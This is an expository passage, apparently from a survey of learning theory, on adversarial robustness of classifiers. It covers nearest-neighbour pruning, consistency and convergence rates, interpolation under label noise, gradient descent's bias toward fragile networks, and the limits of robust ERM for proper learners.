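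If an edge joins every two points that conflict, the smallest removal is the smallest set of points that touches every edge. With two labels, standard matching algorithms find this set quickly. With three or more, finding it is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary and still leaves the classes separated.

Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine datasets and measured the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. For the one-nearest-neighbour rule, pruning increased this distance by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69, while adversarial training reduced it on eight of the nine datasets. These figures are more reliable than those from most robustness tests, because the attack on this rule provably finds the closest adversarial example. But the average covers only test inputs that the rule classified correctly, so it doesn't reflect any loss of accuracy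 from pruning.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later proved that, after pruning, a nearest-neighbour rule is r-consistent for every distribution as long as k/n tends to zero, and so is a kernel rule that meets the two conditions for separated data. Pruning does not work for every rule, however. On a noisy version of the crescents, the pruned nearest-neighbour rule approached a robust accuracy of 0.8, while the pruned histogram rule approached only 0.7.

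### How many neighbours are enough without pruning?

If k stays fixed and labels are noisy, the k-nearest-neighbour rule loses all its robustness as the sample grows. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) prove that the distance from an input x to the nearest point with a different prediction tends to zero. They assume that the inputs have a density, and that the probability of a positive label is continuous around x and strictly between 0 and 1.

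As data accumulates, any small ball around x contains more separate groups of k neighbours. If each label is plus with probability 0.1 and k = 5, a group has a plus majority with probability 0.9 percent, so a thousand groups will contain about nine with a plus majority. The adversary only needs to move x to one of them. Ordinary accuracy falls much less. With k = 1 and the same noise, accuracy tends to 82 percent, compared with 90 percent for the best classifier, but robust accuracy tends to zero at every radius.

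Wang and colleagues show that the k-nearest-neighbour rule becomes robust wherever the Bayes optimal classifier is, if k is of order √(dn log n) for n training points in d dimensions. They considered this k too large for practical use and left open whether the rule needs it. Instead, they proposed a pruned one-nearest-neighbour rule that always keeps training points with high-confidence labels. They had rejected plain pruning because the largest separated subset is unstable, as in the example with two possible cutoffs. The later r-consistency theorem shows that plain pruning reaches the best robust accuracy despite this instability. The rule that keeps all high-confidence points is designed only to match the Bayes optimal classifier, which may itself not be robust.

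Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, found that far fewer neighbours are enough for a closely related goal, which is to match the *neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier*. This classifier agrees with the Bayes optimal classifier on inputs that can occur in the data, and it gives any other input the prediction at the nearest input that can occur.

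In this target, the adversary's radius depends on the input. Suppose plus is the more likely label at x, and let r be the distance from x to the nearest input where plus is not the more likely label. The adversary may then move x by any distance less than κr, where κ is a number below 1. The rule must therefore withstand larger changes to inputs that are farther from the other class. A rule is *neighbourhood consistent* if, for every κ below 1, its robust accuracy against this adversary tends to the best possible standard accuracy.

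The k-nearest-neighbour rule is neighbourhood consistent if k/n tends to zero and k grows faster than log n. The logarithm comes from counting the possible sets of k neighbours. Each set consists of the training inputs inside some ball, and balls in d dimensions have a VC dimension of at most d + 2, so there are at most about n^(d+2) sets. If plus has probability at least 1/2 + Δ at every input in a set, the set's majority label is wrong with probability at most e^(−2kΔ²). The probability that any such set has the wrong majority label is then at most about n^(d+2) · e^(−2kΔ²), which tends to zero if k grows faster than log n.

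Slower growth of k is not enough, as the example with uniform inputs and a plus probability of x shows. Suppose k = C·log n. The interval from 1/2 − Δ to 1/2 − 3Δ/4, where minus is more likely, contains about Δn/4 training inputs, or Δn/(4k) separate groups of k neighbours. Up to lower-order factors, each group has a plus majority with probability at least n^(−CD), where D = −½ ln(1 − 4Δ²). For small enough Δ, CD is below 1, so the number of groups with a plus majority grows without limit. The rule then predicts plus somewhere in the interval, and for κ = 1/2 an adversary can move every input in the interval to that point. The robust accuracy therefore stays below its target by a fixed amount.

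For instance, suppose n is a million, k = 139 (about ten times ln n) and Δ = 0.1. The interval from 0.4 to 0.425 then contains about 180 separate groups. Each has about a 2 percent chance of a plus majority, so three or four of them cause the rule to err. With k = 2,000, the chance that a given group has a plus majority is below one in a billion.

Neighbourhood consistency does not imply r-consistency. In the same example, a rule with enough neighbours converges to the cutoff at 1/2, whose robust accuracy at radius 0.3 is 36 percent. Pruning at that radius raises robust accuracy to about 50 percent but lowers standard accuracy.

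Kernel rules can also be neighbourhood consistent, but the sufficient conditions require a bandwidth h that shrinks very slowly. For the Gaussian kernel, these conditions require h to shrink more slowly than 1/√(log n), which is still 0.27 at a million examples. In an experiment with circles of different sizes and 20 percent label noise, an exponential kernel approached the best possible robust accuracy of 0.8. A polynomial kernel was accurate on unaltered inputs, but its robust accuracy did not converge to 0.8 and was lower for larger κ. The experiment used only three trials of 20 test inputs, so it confirms the direction the theory predicts but not the rates.

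### Rates of convergence under attack

These limits don't give the amount of data a rule needs. Convergence rates require assumptions about the distribution. Recent work assumes that the inputs have a density bounded away from zero on the cube [0, 1]^d and that the function to be learned has smoothness β. For β up to 1, this means that moving the input by a distance t changes the function's value by at most a constant times t^β.

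For regression, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, consider the largest gap between the true value at x and the estimate at any point within r of x. The best achievable worst-case mean square of this gap is of order

r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The first term is the squared change in the true function that an adversary can exploit, and the second is the ordinary rate without an adversary. Peng and Yang found a sum of the same form in 2024 for the largest gap over all inputs. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) prove that a rule that fits noisy training values exactly cannot reach the rate, even under small attacks.

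If β = 1, the attack changes the order of the error only when r exceeds n^(−1/(2+d)). With a million examples, this threshold is about 0.01 in one dimension and 0.32 in ten. Attacks matter less in ten dimensions only because the ordinary error is already large. One estimator reaches the optimal rate by fitting a polynomial to the data around each point, in a window at least as wide as r.

Classification needs wider windows. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) measure a predictor's robust excess, which is its robust risk minus the lowest possible standard risk. They add the predictor's ordinary excess risk to the probability that its prediction changes somewhere within r of the input, and prove that the robust excess lies between half this sum and the whole sum. For the cutoff at 1/2 with r = 0.1 in the earlier example, the ordinary excess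 is 0 and the probability of a change is 0.2. The robust excess is 0.11, which lies between the bounds of 0.1 and 0.2.

The rate also depends on how often the label is nearly a coin toss. Let α be a number such that the probability of a plus label is within t of 1/2 for at most a constant times t^α of the inputs. If αβ is below 1, the best achievable worst-case excess is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

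The second term is r when αβ ≥ 1, with an extra logarithmic factor if αβ = 1 and β > 1. It remains even if the learner knows the distribution. The example has α = β = 1, and its best predictor has excess r + r² for small r.

It arises because the probability of a plus label may cross 1/2 many times. Suppose it rises above 1/2 and falls back below over a distance h. A predictor that keeps the same label across this bump adds about h^(β+1) to its error rate. A predictor that changes its label there creates a boundary, which exposes about r of the inputs to attack. These two errors are equal when h is about r^(1/(β+1)), so a robust classifier should smooth away narrower bumps. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, this width is about 0.1, ten times the adversary's reach.

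Such smoothing can conflict with ordinary accuracy. In one dimension with β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = n^(−1/2), the best robust excess is of order n^(−3/8), but a rule that also has the best ordinary rate can only achieve a robust excess of order n^(−1/3). Such a rule still becomes both accurate and robust in this case, but its robust excess shrinks more slowly. Ignoring constants, the two robust excesses differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 at a million examples.

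Zhang and colleagues also built a classifier that chooses its window widths by counting robust errors on held-out data. They tested it on 569 breast tumours, using three measurements of cell nuclei. Averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08, its test error was 6.4 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for pruned nearest neighbours and 9.6 percent for the robust one-nearest-neighbour rule of Wang and colleagues. Two adversarially trained neural networks came closer, with errors of 6.8 and 7.0 percent.

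Like a histogram rule, this classifier divides the cube into cells, and it gives a default label to cells with too little data. The density assumption excludes the kind of gap that made the histogram rule fail. The guarantee does not apply to data with such a gap, and the classifier would have to rely on its robust errors on held-out data to detect that its cells were too narrow.

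## What happens when a rule fits its training data exactly?

A rule that fits its training data exactly can still become accurate, but it may be fragile. If some training labels are wrong, the predictor reproduces those errors at the training points, and an adversary can move other inputs onto them. If all the labels are right, many predictors fit the sample, and gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can produce a fragile one even though a robust one of the same size exists.

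### Interpolating rules can be consistent

A rule *interpolates* if it fits every sample, including those with wrong labels. The one-nearest-neighbour rule interpolates, and with noisy labels its error stays above the best possible. Many statisticians assumed that all interpolating rules had this problem. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) quotes a textbook that rejects an estimator as unreasonable because it may interpolate the data.

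They then construct an interpolating rule that is consistent. It takes a weighted vote among the k nearest training points, where a point at distance s from the query has weight 1/s^δ. This weight grows without limit as s approaches zero, so the prediction at a training point is always that point's own label. Elsewhere, many neighbours contribute to the vote and the noise averages out. The regression version converges at the best possible rate if the inputs are uniform on a suitable region of d dimensions, the label probabilities vary smoothly, δ is below d/2 and k grows at the right pace.

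Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) proved in *Benefit of Interpolation in Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* that the classification version also reaches the best rate. Its error is lower than that of the ordinary k-nearest-neighbour vote when δ is small, but higher when δ is large.

A rough calculation shows how the rule can repeat every wrong training label while mispredicting few other inputs. Let d = 3, δ = 1 and k = 100, suppose 10 percent of the training labels are wrong, and let R be the radius of the ball that contains the 100 neighbours. The average weight of a neighbour is about 1.5/R, and correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about 80, so the correct side leads by about 120/R. A mislabelled point can overturn this lead only within a distance of about R/120. A ball of that radius fills about one part in 1.7 million of the neighbourhood. Together, the wrong regions contain about six inputs in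 a million, and this share shrinks like 1/k² as k grows.

### Wrong regions that become dense

These regions are tiny but spread throughout the domain. Belkin and colleagues assume that the inputs have a positive density on a bounded, closed domain and that every label has some chance of being wrong. For any ε, a finite number of balls of radius ε cover the domain. With enough data, every ball contains a mislabelled training point, where an interpolating predictor disagrees with the Bayes optimal classifier. Every point of the domain is therefore within 2ε of a point where the two disagree.

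If the rule is also consistent, the probability of disagreement tends to zero even as the points of disagreement become dense. The errors have the same structure as those of the grid classifiers g_n, but they come from label noise rather than a contrived rule. If the Bayes optimal classifier's boundary has probability zero, the robust risk tends to 1 at any fixed radius. The argument uses only the predictor's repetition of its training labels, so it does not apply to a nearest-neighbour rule that averages over enough neighbours.

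An older interpolating rule, the *Hilbert kernel* estimate of Devroye and colleagues, weights all training points by a power of their distance from the input. They proved that it is consistent, but that at any fixed input its predictions almost surely do not converge as the training set grows, even if the true function is constant. Belkin and colleagues expect their own rules to behave the same way.

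### How much noisy data is enough?

Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1], every true label is 0, noise flips each training label with probability 5 percent, and the adversary can move an input by up to 0.05. Divide the interval into 20 cells of length 0.05. Each training example has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of landing in a given cell with a flipped label. With m examples, the probability that some cell has no flipped label is at most 20 · e^(−0.0025m), which drops below 1 percent at m = 3,041.

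Every input is then within 0.05 of a mislabelled training point in the same cell, so any predictor that fits this sample has a robust risk of 1. About 152 wrong labels are enough to cause this, even though the constant predictor 0 would be perfectly robust.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this calculation. The proof assumes that a set of small balls contains much of the probability, that each ball has at least a minimum share of it, and that all points in a ball have the same true label. It's unclear whether real datasets contain such balls.

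Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed both conditions. Let ρ be the adversary's radius and η the probability that noise flips a label, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all possible inputs. If

m ≥ (8N/η) · ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the m noisy examples has a robust risk of at least 1/4. The only condition on the inputs is that they lie in a bounded region.

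To see why, we can assign each input to one of the balls that contain it. Balls with probability below 1/(2N) together hold less than half the total probability, so the other balls hold at least half. In each of these other balls, the more common true label accounts for at least half of the ball's probability. With this much data, every such ball very likely contains a training point with that true label and a flipped training label. All inputs in the ball with the same true label are within ρ of that point, so the adversary succeeds on them. Across these balls, such inputs make up at least a quarter of the total probability.

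In the example with 20 cells, the formula requires 26,541 examples just to guarantee a robust risk of at most 1/4. It is looser than the direct calculation because it has to hold for every distribution.

### Why the law says little about images

The number of balls grows exponentially with dimension. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if an adversary can change each by up to 0.2, covering the cube of all possible images takes 5^784 balls, or about 10^548. Yet Sanyal and colleagues observed the effect of label noise on networks trained on 50,000 MNIST images.

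Paleka and Sanyal show that the gap isn't explained by the fact that images occupy only a small part of the cube. On CIFAR-10, an adversary fooled a network on 80 percent of inputs with a radius of 0.004 when 10 percent of the labels were noisy, and with a radius of 0.001 when 70 percent were. If the law explained this trade-off, a sevenfold increase in noise would compensate for a fourfold reduction in radius, which implies a dimension of ln 7/ln 4, or about 1.4, surely too low for photographs.

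A better but equally general formula cannot close the gap either. If inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions and the true label depends on whether one coordinate exceeds 1/2, some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy examples (about 19 trillion when d = 3,072) and still has a robust risk close to zero for large d. The classifier gives the true label everywhere except at the mislabelled points, which are so far apart that few inputs lie near any of them.

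The missing factor is probably the shape of the regions that real networks misclassify. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with inputs that lie on a line in the plane. One class of predictors can cover each mislabelled point with a vanishingly short interval, which does little harm. In the other class, each misclassified region is shaped like a T, with a narrow stem that touches the line at the mislabelled point and a wide bar just above the line. Inputs under the bar are classified correctly, but an adversary can push them up into it. With these T-shaped regions, a number of examples proportional to 1/η is enough to make a constant fraction of inputs vulnerable.

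They conjecture that networks with one hidden layer have a similar weakness on some distributions, so that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of neurons.

### What networks trained on noisy labels do

Experiments on real networks agree qualitatively with these theorems. Sanyal and colleagues added random label noise to MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained networks until they made no training errors. The networks became more vulnerable as the noise increased. The original datasets also contain some mislabelled images. Adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of these, as well as some correctly labelled but unusual images, such as a rare kind of dog. Failing to fit the unusual images may partly explain why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy.

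However, random flips overstate how much human labeling errors harm robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels chosen by majority vote among three people. About 9 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40 percent of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. On both datasets, these mistakes reduced robustness less than the same number of random flips did. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

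One likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images, which have few other images nearby. Consistent with this, the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images scored above average on a measure of how atypical an image is. Random flips also land in dense regions, where each one endangers many inputs. Paleka and Sanyal prove that, with twice the radius and a logarithmic factor more data, random flips cause at least half as much robust risk as flips chosen by an attacker.

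Label noise causes fragility, but it can't be the only cause. Sanyal and colleagues report that removing the noisy labels does not make a network robust.

### Benign overfitting in linear models

*Benign overfitting* is near-optimal prediction by a model that fits noisy data exactly. Researchers understand it best in linear regression with more features than examples, where the usual rule picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data. Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that, if the noise isn't too small, this rule's standard risk tends to zero as the sample grows, while its adversarial risk grows without limit. Both risks are mean squared distances from the true function.

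Suppose each input has a million independent features, each with variance one millionth, so a typical input has length 1. The true answer is always 0, but the training labels contain noise with standard deviation 0.1. In so many dimensions, 1,000 training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other. The smallest coefficients that fit the labels exactly are therefore close to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The squared length of this sum is about 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

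A new input is nearly perpendicular to the coefficient vector, so the typical prediction error is about 0.003. But an adversary with radius 0.1 can move the input along this vector and change the prediction by 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32, roughly a hundred times the typical error. If the sample grows and the number of features grows faster, the typical error goes to zero while the coefficient vector keeps getting longer.

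This result depends on noise, because without it the fitted coefficient vector is a projection of the true one and cannot be longer. The usual remedy for a long coefficient vector is *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on its size. Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions, no setting of the penalty makes both risks small. They also extend the divergence result to two-layer networks, but only when the weights move so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model.

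*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) reaches a more favourable conclusion for linear classifiers adversarially trained on a mixture of two classes. Under moderate perturbations, these classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible standard and robust risk. This is consistent with Paleka and Sanyal's law, because in high dimension the training set can be far too small for the law to apply. Fitting noise is therefore compatible with robustness on some data, but there is no particular reason to expect such robustness from a rule that ignores the adversary during training.

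### Why gradient descent can prefer fragile networks

With clean labels, the choice among predictors that fit the sample determines whether the rule is robust. A training method's *implicit bias* is its tendency to choose one kind of solution without anyone specifying it. Gradient descent on neural networks has an implicit bias related to the maximum-margin rule's bias toward small coefficients.

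Lyu and Li and, separately, Ji and Telgarsky identified this tendency for two-layer ReLU networks trained by *gradient flow*, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough that the network classifies every example correctly, the weights keep growing, but their proportions approach those of a solution to the first-order optimality conditions for finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This optimization problem maximizes a margin measured in the space of weights, whereas the adversary moves the input.

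Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) work out the consequences for clustered data in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. The inputs have d dimensions and come from k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the clusters are far apart. k can't be too large relative to d, and each label must apply to at least a fixed fraction of the clusters.

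If the sample has at least k·ln²(d) examples and gradient flow reaches a low training loss, then with high probability:

- The network it approaches is accurate on fresh inputs, however many neurons it has.
- An adversary can fool it on almost every input with a perturbation of order √(d/k).
- Another two-layer network, with as few as k neurons, is equally accurate and resists perturbations of size √d/8.

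These theorems hold for large d and for samples that aren't astronomically large. The gap between the two networks' radii grows like √k.

Suppose the data lie in d = 10,000 dimensions and form k = 25 very tight clusters, 12 labelled plus and 13 labelled minus, whose centres are perpendicular and have length 100. The robust network has one neuron for each cluster, which responds to inputs near that cluster's centre and is off for all other clusters. The adversary must move an input at the centre by 50 to switch its neuron off.

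A linear classifier can also separate these clusters. It adds up the plus centres, subtracts the minus centres, and predicts the sign of the input's inner product with the result. Only one term of the sum contributes to each centre's score, but an adversary can move the input so that all 25 terms shift slightly towards the wrong sign. A total movement of √(10,000/25) = 20 is enough. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU network, although nonlinear, is sensitive to all the clusters in much the same way.

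Such a solution can fit the data with smaller weights because sharing a neuron gives each cluster a higher score for the same total of squared weights. To recognize the 12 plus clusters, a network can use 12 separate neurons, each pointing at one centre, or a single shared neuron pointing at the average of the centres. The shared neuron's direction has a cosine of 1/√12 with each centre, which gives each cluster a score of 0.29. If the same total of squared weights is split equally among 12 separate neurons, each cluster's score is only 1/12, or 0.083. Sharing therefore makes the score about 3.5 times as high.

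The perturbation also depends only on the cluster centres and the label. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other label, makes the network misclassify almost every input, and it does the same to every other two-layer network that gradient flow could approach on such data. This gives a concrete explanation of why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks of different widths, without assuming that the networks' scores and gradients are close everywhere.

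Frei and colleagues note that other theorems suggest a network needs many parameters to fit data smoothly. Their own result holds at every width, so adding neurons alone doesn't help. The one-nearest-neighbour rule fits the same training data but is robust if the clusters are tight, as it is on other well-separated data.

Earlier, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proved fragility only at the training points, and only when those points are nearly perpendicular, which requires fewer points than dimensions. Fragility can also come from directions in which the data doesn't vary. According to *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023), Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi proved that training on data in a low-dimensional subspace leaves networks open to perturbations perpendicular to that subspace. Using smaller starting weights or penalizing large weights reduced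 this vulnerability.

### Feature averaging

Frei and colleagues characterize the limit of training, but not how the weights reach it. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) follows the weights through a finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent, assuming exactly perpendicular centres, small starting weights and fixed output weights. After enough steps, the weights of every neuron that pushes the output toward plus point almost exactly in the direction of the average of the plus centres, and the weights of those that push it toward minus point in the direction of the average of the minus centres. The network is then nearly perfect on clean inputs, but its robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k) is nearly zero.

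They propose training the network to identify each input's cluster, then deriving the plus or minus label from the cluster. Gradient descent then learns neurons that each align with a single cluster centre, and the resulting classifier resists perturbations of order √d. No classifier can do better by more than a constant factor, because the distance between clusters is also of order √d.

Finer labels alone do not guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues construct a network whose neurons each combine one centre with the sum of all centres on the same side. It identifies the clusters almost perfectly but is as fragile as the averaging network. The remedy therefore also depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which happens to favour robust solutions in this task.

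The theorems require the dimension d to be at least of order k^10, where k is the number of clusters. For 10 clusters, that is about 10 billion dimensions if the hidden constant is near 1. The same two patterns appeared in a simulation with 10 clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, so the requirement is probably much stricter than necessary.

Li and colleagues also looked for averaging in ResNet18, a common image network. They took a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10, merged the dataset's ten classes into two groups of five, and retrained only the last two layers. With two labels, the weights for each group aligned about equally with the average features of each of its five classes, while with ten labels, each set of weights aligned mainly with one class.

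To measure robustness, they trained whole ResNet18 networks from scratch on the merged CIFAR-10 classes and on odd versus even MNIST digits. Networks trained on all ten labels kept more of their two-way accuracy under a multi-step gradient attack than networks trained on only two. Sanyal and colleagues had already found that finer labels improve robustness on CIFAR-100.

The benefit of finer labels has been measured on real networks, but the explanation by feature averaging has been proved only for two-layer networks on artificial clusters. Ten labels carry more information than two, and real networks may benefit from that information in other ways. Using finer labels also requires someone to know what the clusters are, and in an ordinary ten-class task, each class may contain clusters that nobody has labelled.

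### Changing the neurons instead of the labels

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, propose a different remedy, which keeps the two labels and changes the neuron. Their *polynomial ReLU* multiplies the output of an ordinary ReLU neuron by the cosine between the input and the neuron's weights, raised to the power p − 1. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary neuron, and a larger p makes the neuron respond more weakly to inputs that aren't closely aligned with its weights.

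The earlier comparison of 12 separate neurons with a shared one suggests why this works. With p = 3, the shared neuron's score falls from 0.29 to 0.29³, or 0.024, while the separate neurons still score 0.083 because their cosine is 1. The two arrangements are equally efficient at p = 2, and the separate neurons are more efficient at higher p.

Min and Vidal (2025) later proved a theorem with the same threshold on p, in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. They scale the cluster centres to length 1, so no accurate classifier can resist perturbations of √2/2, or about 0.71. If p is above 2 and the clusters are tight, gradient flow finds a classifier that comes close to this limit. The proof assumes a squared loss, small starting weights and the same number of examples from each cluster.

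In a simulation with 12 plus clusters and 8 minus clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the network with p = 3 was nearly as robust as possible. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network was not, and neither was a deeper network, a network with tanh activations or a linear classifier. With neurons suited to the data, training found a robust classifier without adversarial examples. But this choice of neuron relies on the clusters being perpendicular, and the theorem gives no guarantee for data with a different structure.

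### How long does gradient descent take?

Even if the implicit bias favours a robust solution, gradient descent can take very long to reach it. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies perhaps the smallest possible case, a network with two ReLU neurons trained on two points, −1 with label minus and 1 with label plus. The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Gradient descent converges to it, but for almost all starting weights that already classify both points correctly, the remaining distance after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln(t).

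The boundary's position is the difference between the two neurons' bias terms divided by the difference between their input weights. The bias difference tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights. The weight difference grows only logarithmically, because the gradient becomes exponentially small as the scores grow. With the usual starting biases of zero, the boundary begins at 0. Training first moves it away from 0, because the neuron with the smaller weight learns faster, and then moves it back very slowly.

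Of 10,000 simulated runs, 2,368 learned to classify both points correctly. The numerator's limit was at least 1 in about 10 percent of these. With a numerator of 1, the denominator must reach 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of its best position. At the step size in the simulations, that would take more than 10^40 steps.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow. It is for the last hundredth of the distance, but the practical loss of robustness in this example is small. By the same formula, the boundary is within about 0.09 of its best position after a million steps, so an adversary still has to move a training point by more than 0.9. The fragile networks on clustered data have a more serious problem, because more training brings them closer to a solution that is itself fragile.

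## Is it enough to fit every perturbation of the training data?

Fitting every perturbation of the training data often produces a robust predictor, but not always. For some very simple classes, a rule that must return a member of the class can't guarantee low robust risk with any fixed number of examples, even though the class contains a robust member. Another problem is that training minimizes a smooth loss instead of the number of errors, and this loss can approach its minimum while the robust risk stays at 1.

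### Robust ERM

The usual defence for neural networks is *adversarial training*. At each step, an attack searches for perturbations of the training inputs that the network gets wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to correct those errors. *Robust empirical risk minimization* (robust ERM) is the idealized version, in which the search and the adjustment always succeed. It returns a hypothesis h from the class that minimizes

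(1/m) · Σ max over x′ in U(x_i) of 1{h(x′) ≠ y_i},

which is the share of the m training examples that some perturbation breaks.

This fixes the problem in the grid example. Every training input has a grid point within the adversary's reach, so a single training example rules out the grid classifier.

The earlier result about finite classes follows from a short counting argument. Suppose some hypothesis in the class has zero robust risk. A hypothesis with robust risk above ε fits every perturbation of m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. With N hypotheses, ln(N/δ)/ε examples are therefore enough for a robust risk of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 hypotheses, 231 examples give a robust risk of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence.

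This count is useless for an infinite class. For standard risk, we can instead use a finite VC dimension, which keeps training error close to risk for all hypotheses at once. It does not guarantee the same for robust risk.

### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. Three inputs are enough to show the idea. Let the inputs be 0, 1 and 2, all labelled plus, and let the adversary's radius be 0.1, so that the three perturbation sets don't overlap. The class has three hypotheses:

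- h_0 outputs minus at 0.05 and plus everywhere else.
- h_1 outputs minus at 1.05 and plus everywhere else.
- h_2 outputs minus at 2.05 and plus everywhere else.

All three label the unperturbed inputs correctly, but an adversary can break each of them at one input.

Now suppose the data are uniform over two of the three inputs, and the learner does not know which two. The class always contains a robust hypothesis, the one whose error lies near the missing input. If the learner sees a single example, at 0, it should reject h_0, but it has no basis for choosing between h_1 and h_2. If the other input is 1, h_1 has robust risk 1/2 and h_2 has robust risk 0, and if the other input is 2, these values are reversed. The learner's robust risk, averaged over the two cases, is therefore at least 1/4. A majority vote of the three hypotheses would output plus everywhere and be perfectly robust, but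 a proper learner cannot return it because it is not in the class.

The same construction defeats a learner with m examples:

1. Choose 3m inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap, and label them all plus.
2. For every way of selecting m of these inputs, add one hypothesis to the class. It outputs minus at one point in the perturbation set of each selected input, and plus everywhere else. These error points are private, meaning that no two hypotheses share one, and none of them is among the 3m inputs.
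3. Let the data be uniform over some 2m of the inputs. The hypothesis whose errors lie near the other m inputs has zero robust risk.
4. Give the learner m examples.

At least 2m of the 3m inputs remain unseen, and each of these has at least an even chance of belonging to the data. Any hypothesis the learner returns is broken at m inputs. Seen inputs certainly belong to the data, so the learner does best if all m broken inputs are unseen. Even then, on average at least m/2 of them belong to the data, which is a quarter of the data's 2m inputs.

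So for every proper rule, some choice of the 2m inputs makes the expected robust risk at least 1/4. Because risk never exceeds 1, it is above 1/8 with probability at least (1/4 − 1/8)/(7/8) = 1/7, which matches the theorem. The 1/7 could be raised to 1/3, because a member of this class is broken on at most half of the data, so the maximum risk in the calculation can be 1/2 instead of 1.

The class still has VC dimension 1, because no two points can take all four labellings. Two error points of the same hypothesis always get the same label, two error points of different hypotheses never both get minus, and every other point always gets plus.

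With many more than m examples, the learner would probably see all 2m inputs, and robust ERM would succeed. To rule out every sample size, Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, giving each its own block of inputs. They also change each hypothesis to output minus on the inputs of all the other blocks. A hypothesis from the wrong block would then have robust risk 1, so returning one doesn't help the learner. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1, but for any sample size, a proper learner fails on the block built for that size.

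This theorem applies to every proper rule, not only robust ERM. Breaking ties differently, adding a penalty or minimizing some other measure of robust error doesn't help as long as the output stays in the class.

A nonuniform guarantee is still possible here. The combined class is countable, so structural risk minimization can treat each hypothesis as a separate part of the class and use robust training error in place of training error. For a single hypothesis, this error is an average of independent zeros and ones, so the earlier argument works without using VC dimension. The rule is proper, and the sample size it needs depends on the comparison hypothesis but not on the distribution. Proper learners can therefore achieve the nonuniform robust guarantee on this class, but not the robust PAC guarantee.

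### Why the robust loss can be complex when the class is simple

Each hypothesis h defines a *robust loss*, a function that equals 1 on a labelled example (x, y) if h gives some point of U(x) a label other than y, and 0 otherwise. If the robust losses of a class have finite VC dimension, robust ERM works, and the sample size it needs grows in proportion to that dimension. Without an adversary, this dimension equals d, the VC dimension of the class itself.

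With an adversary, the VC dimension of the robust losses can be arbitrarily large even when d = 1. Take m inputs with disjoint perturbation sets, all labelled plus. For each of the 2^m subsets of these inputs, add one hypothesis that predicts minus somewhere in the perturbation set of each input in the subset, at points where no other hypothesis does, and plus everywhere else. Each hypothesis then has robust loss 1 on exactly the inputs in its subset, so the robust losses can label the m examples in every possible way.

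This is possible because a robust error depends on the labels of all the points in U(x). The VC dimension limits how many labelings the class can produce on a fixed set of points, but each hypothesis can misclassify a different point in the same perturbation set. In the class with 3m inputs, at most one hypothesis errs at any given point, yet every hypothesis errs somewhere in a third of the perturbation sets. A training example reveals errors only in its own perturbation set, whereas the grid classifier had errors in every example's perturbation set.

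The construction needs large perturbation sets to hold all the private errors. Suppose each U(x) contains at most k points. Then m perturbation sets contain at most mk points, and a class with d = 1 can label these in at most mk + 1 ways. It can produce all 2^m patterns of robust loss only if 2^m ≤ mk + 1. The dimension of the robust loss is therefore at most 13 for k = 1,000 and at most 24 for k = 1,000,000. For general d, it is at most of order d·log k.

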